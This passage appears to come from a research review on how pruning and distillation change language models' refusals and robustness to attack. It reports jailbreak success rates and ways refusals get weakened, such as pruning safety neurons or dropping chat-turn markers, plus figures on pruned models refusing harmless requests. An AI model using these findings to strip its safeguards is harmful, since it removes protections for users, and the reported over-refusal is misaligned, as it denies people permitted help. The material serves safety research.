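Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, remove weights that contribute more to a model's harmful replies than to its safe ones. They prune one part of the network at a time, recalculate the weights' contributions after each step, and stop after removing about 3% of all weights. They search over several pruning sequences and keep those that make harmful replies less likely while preserving safe ones.

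The table covers Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Another language model rated usefulness from 1 to 10. The last row shows results for a defence that adds long safety instructions to every prompt.

| Version | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| 3% removed at once | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| 3% removed step by step | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
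| Original with safety instructions | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |

This is the same Mistral model whose refusals barely changed in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, so the effect depends on which weights pruning removes. Removing the same share of weights in a single uniform pass nearly destroyed the model's usefulness. Step-by-step pruning also made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks. Four automated attacks succeeded 46–54% of the time against the original model and 1–22% of the time after pruning.

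The main drawback is that the pruned model refuses nearly half of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, twice as many as before. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model likewise refused 65% of them, up from 42.5%. But a general increase in refusals doesn't explain every result. In a Llama 3 model whose safety training had been weakened by later fine-tuning, unsafe replies fell from 20.2% to 3.7% and refusals of harmless requests from 43.0% to 24.3%.

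The true rates of unsafe replies are probably higher than these figures, both before and after pruning, because the classifier that labelled the replies detected only 69% of unsafe content in its developer's tests. Si and colleagues found that its labels matched a second judge's on 84% of replies.

Their method is a safety measure more than a form of compression, since removing 3% of the weights saves little memory and left Mistral's response time at about 70 milliseconds. But it also worked on a compressed model, reducing unsafe replies from 20.7% to 3.8% in an 8-bit copy of Mistral 7B.

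Other researchers try to make refusals depend on more of the network, so that pruning can't easily remove them. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually remove the neurons that matter most for safety while fine-tuning the rest of the model to refuse without them. Across four models, this reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%. *Mask2Shield* (2026) trains models to refuse while such neurons are temporarily switched off. When the researchers then pruned safety neurons, 80 to 279 of 313 harmful prompts succeeded against the ordinary models, compared with 1 to 44 against the protected ones. Both defences target attackers who prune a model to remove its refusals, but spreading refusals across more neurons should also reduce the damage when an engineer prunes a model to save memory.

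## Does a distilled model keep its teacher's resistance?

A small image classifier can inherit much of a robust teacher's resistance to attack, but reliably only if its training includes adversarial images. Distilled language models often refuse harmful requests less often than comparable chat models do, and the content of their training data seems to explain more of this difference than their size does.

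### How a student matches its teacher

In the standard method, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the teacher computes a score z_i for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a picture scores 10 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At T = 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, which makes it much clearer that the picture looks more like a dog than a truck. The student trains at the same temperature to minimize

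α T² · D(teacher, student) + (1 − α) · L(student, label).

D measures the difference between the teacher's and student's softened probabilities, L is the ordinary loss on the true label, and α sets the balance between them. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that a high temperature produces. After training, the student runs at T = 1. In one test on MNIST digits, a network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also learned from a larger teacher, which made 67.

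This loss compares the networks only on the training images, so it doesn't control how the student's output changes near them. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every ordinary example. A teacher with the score 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and a student with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ then agree on all of those examples. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can move the teacher's score by at most 0.1 and the student's by as much as 0.5.

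*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, and proposes also training the student to match the teacher's input gradients. The student in the example would not meet this requirement. Under certain assumptions, a student trained this way is provably at least as robust as its teacher.

### Defensive distillation

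In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used distillation to protect a network rather than shrink it. They trained one network at a high temperature, trained a second network with the same architecture on its softened outputs, and ran the second at a temperature of 1. Their attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They argued that distillation had made the network smoother, and found that it could shrink the gradients an attacker uses by a factor of 10³⁰.

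The gradients had shrunk because the class scores were larger. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, because the formula divides them by 100 during training. At T = 1 the scores keep their full size and mask the gradients, as large scores did in Galloway and colleagues' binarized networks.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to a standard attack, one of which was to reduce the scores again before computing gradients. The modified attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of digit images to a class the attacker chose. Their stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) succeeded on every image in both the digit dataset and CIFAR-10. The defended networks required somewhat larger changes to the images, but on CIFAR-10 the largest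 change needed to any pixel averaged 0.023, which is below the usual test limit of 0.031.

Since the student was as large as its teacher, this episode says little about compression.

### Robust distillation into small classifiers

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, a network with 2.3 million parameters. The ResNet18 teacher has about 5 times as many parameters, and the wide residual network has about 20 times as many. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the students were trained only on clean images. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, which could change each pixel by at most 8/255.

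| Teacher | Teacher, robust | Student, clean | Student, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 0.0% | 93.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 44.5% | 76.9% | 38.2% |
| Wide network, adversarial training | 45.8% | 92.5% | 5.5% |
| Wide network, TRADES | 56.6% | 85.6% | 21.7% |

The student of the robust ResNet18 kept most of its teacher's robustness without being trained on any attacked images. The adversarially trained wide network was slightly more robust than the ResNet18, but its student kept almost none of that robustness. This student was also 8 points more accurate than its teacher on clean images, so it can't have been copying the teacher closely.

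Learning from the true labels has a similar effect. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.95 for the student of the robust ResNet18, the student's clean accuracy rose from 76.9% to 91.6%, but its robust accuracy fell from 38.2% to 9.7%.

Their remedy, ARD, attacks the student during training and teaches it to give the same output on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one:

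min over θ of the average of [ α T² · D(teacher(x), student(x + δ)) + (1 − α) · L(student(x), y) ].

Here θ is the student's weights and δ is the change that PGD finds against the student. The next table compares ARD with training the same small network without a teacher. The last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Training of MobileNetV2 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
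|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.5% | 46.9% | 42% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.6% | 44.8% | 46% |
| ARD, ordinary ResNet18 as teacher | 84.2% | 44.6% | 47% |
| ARD, robust ResNet18 as teacher | 79.5% | 50.2% | 37% |
| ARD, TRADES wide network as teacher | 82.6% | 50.4% | 39% |

With a robust teacher, the student gained more than 3 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training alone, and it kept this advantage under a 1,000-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-100 the gain was nearly 5 points (27.6% versus 22.8%), which brought the student within a point of its teacher.

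The larger teacher's extra robustness mostly didn't carry over to its student. The wide network's robust accuracy was 12 points higher than the ResNet18's, but their students differed by only 0.2 points. The wide network's student remained 6 points below its teacher, as might be expected if a small network can't fit the data as smoothly regardless of how it is trained. Distilling the robust ResNet18 into another ResNet18 raised robust accuracy from 44.5% to 51.2%, so the method helps even when the student is the same size as its teacher.

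Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) trains the student on attacked images, so even a teacher with no robustness produced a student with 44.6% robust accuracy. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites research that similarly concluded that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation transfers it efficiently.

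Later work supports the transfer of robustness but suggests that a more robust teacher is not always a better one. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that compact students can systematically acquire robustness from large teachers. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classes a CIFAR-10 teacher with 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack as bad and one with 56.9% as good.

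AutoAttack has also become a standard test for the students. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses it to compare six robust distillation methods with adversarial training. One of its small networks, trained without a teacher, scored 42.3% under PGD and 40.9% under AutoAttack, so Goldblum and colleagues' PGD figures are probably slightly too high. The method in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) trains the student on both images altered to fool it and images altered in the teacher's favour. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the student methods compared.

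### Distilled reasoning models

Developers often distil a language model by fine-tuning the student on text generated by the teacher. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It also released six students, which were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples from R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1's own training included a stage that rewarded safe replies, but DeepSeek documents no safety training for the students.

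R1 had little resistance to jailbreaks to pass on. In DeepSeek's tests, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), jailbreaks raised its rate of unsafe replies from 25.2% to 85.9%. A student could therefore copy R1 perfectly and still be easy to jailbreak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without R1's reasoning training. This suggests that the reasoning training may weaken safety.

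*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each student with a chat model of the same size and family. The table shows how the models answered risky questions in Chinese, without jailbreaks.

| Student | Refusals, chat model | Refusals, student | Harmful replies, chat model | Harmful replies, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
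| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

Zhang, Lei and colleagues conclude that distillation generally reduces safety. On average, the students did refuse slightly less often, but their rate of harmful replies also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%. That rate rose only for students of the two chat models that had given no harmful replies.

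The comparison also doesn't show what distillation removed from those two models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* points out that DeepSeek made the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students from base models, which hadn't had chat training. These students never had the chat models' safety training, so distillation couldn't have removed it.

The largest student looks less safe when tested with attacks. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, adding text to the end of harmful prompts to encourage compliance succeeded 58.6% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter student, compared with 7.9% for a Llama chat model of the same size. Yet this student gave fewer harmful replies than its chat counterpart in the Chinese test, so testing only plain requests can miss a loss of resistance to attack. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts a reply as unsafe if either the written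 reasoning or the final answer is harmful. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the reasoning in R1 models was a greater safety concern than their final answers. It also found that a distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained model it came from.

Distillation doesn't always weaken a model's resistance. When DeepSeek distilled a later version of R1 into Qwen3-8B, the rate of unsafe replies under a stronger form of the same attack fell from 16.1% to 9.0%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports mixed results. Distilled models handled jailbreak versions of moral questions correctly 62.4% of the time, compared with 70.4% for ordinary chat models, even though they refused far more of the harmless versions (32.0% compared with 0.5%). But in one test they leaked private information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5%.

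Comparing the R1 students doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Among the four Qwen students, harmful replies to the Chinese questions fell steadily as size increased, but the larger chat models were also safer before distillation. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, whose tests included attacks, the larger R1 students tended to be less safe.

### Distillation without a change in size

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with small chat models that already refused harmful requests. They distilled larger models of the same family into them, using only harmless instructions. As a control, they fine-tuned the same small models on the same instructions without a teacher, so the versions being compared were the same size. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful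 requests from two test sets.

| Model and test | Original | Fine-tuned, no teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

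The models kept all their parameters, so parameter loss can't explain these increases. For Qwen on both tests and Gemma on SORRY-Bench, fine-tuning without a teacher did as much damage as distillation, so training on data without refusals is enough to weaken refusals. But distillation did more damage to Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, so learning from a teacher's probabilities can weaken refusals further.

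The format of the training data also mattered. The models in the table trained on text with markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Without the markers, distillation raised Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench by 3 points instead of 35. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that training on harmless conversations overwrites a link between these markers and refusal.

Their remedy is to train without the markers and deploy with them, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the markers out. When the test prompts also lacked the markers, the version of Gemma trained this way complied with 41.0% of the requests, compared with 19.9% for the original.

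Budathoki and colleagues also measured the models' refusal direction. Training without the markers barely changed it, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.97 in all three models. But that version of Llama complied with 29.8% of HarmBench requests, up from 12.2%. Refusals also weakened in Kadadekar's quantized models, although the direction stayed intact.

### Adding refusals to the training data

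If missing refusals cause much of the damage, adding refusals should repair it. Zhang, Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the R1 students on about 50,000 samples that combined safety instructions with worked reasoning. The average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and harmful replies fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. Both results were better than those of the chat models. No model lost more than about 4 points on any of three reasoning tests.

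Developers can also change what the teacher writes. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) prompted the teacher to show more awareness of safety in its reasoning. Attacks then succeeded much less often against all four students than they did after ordinary distillation, and the students' reasoning ability hardly changed.

But training on a safe teacher's replies can make a student easier to jailbreak. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them. On a separate multilingual test, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The success rate against Gemma 2 2B rose from 5.0% to 21.6% after distillation, and the rate against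 Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3 8B showed no significant change. The rate also rose by nearly 7 percentage points for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, so small student size doesn't fully explain the effect.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues partly blame the students' vulnerability to jailbreaks on "boundary" replies, which are safe but discuss sensitive subjects instead of simply refusing. A language model judge classified a third of o1-mini's replies as boundary replies. Removing them lowered the jailbreak success rate for two of the students but did not reverse the students' losses in mathematics.

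Some researchers avoid the mismatch between teacher and student by training the student on its own refusals. *ThinkSafe* (2026) used this method to reduce Qwen3-8B's average score for unsafe behaviour from 19.6% to 4.5%. Two models of similar size but different families lost reasoning ability when they were trained on each other's safety data instead.

Learning from a much weaker teacher can make a model less useful in general. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about half of its general usefulness after training on safety reasoning written by the smallest model distilled from R1. However, larger teachers didn't always produce safer students.
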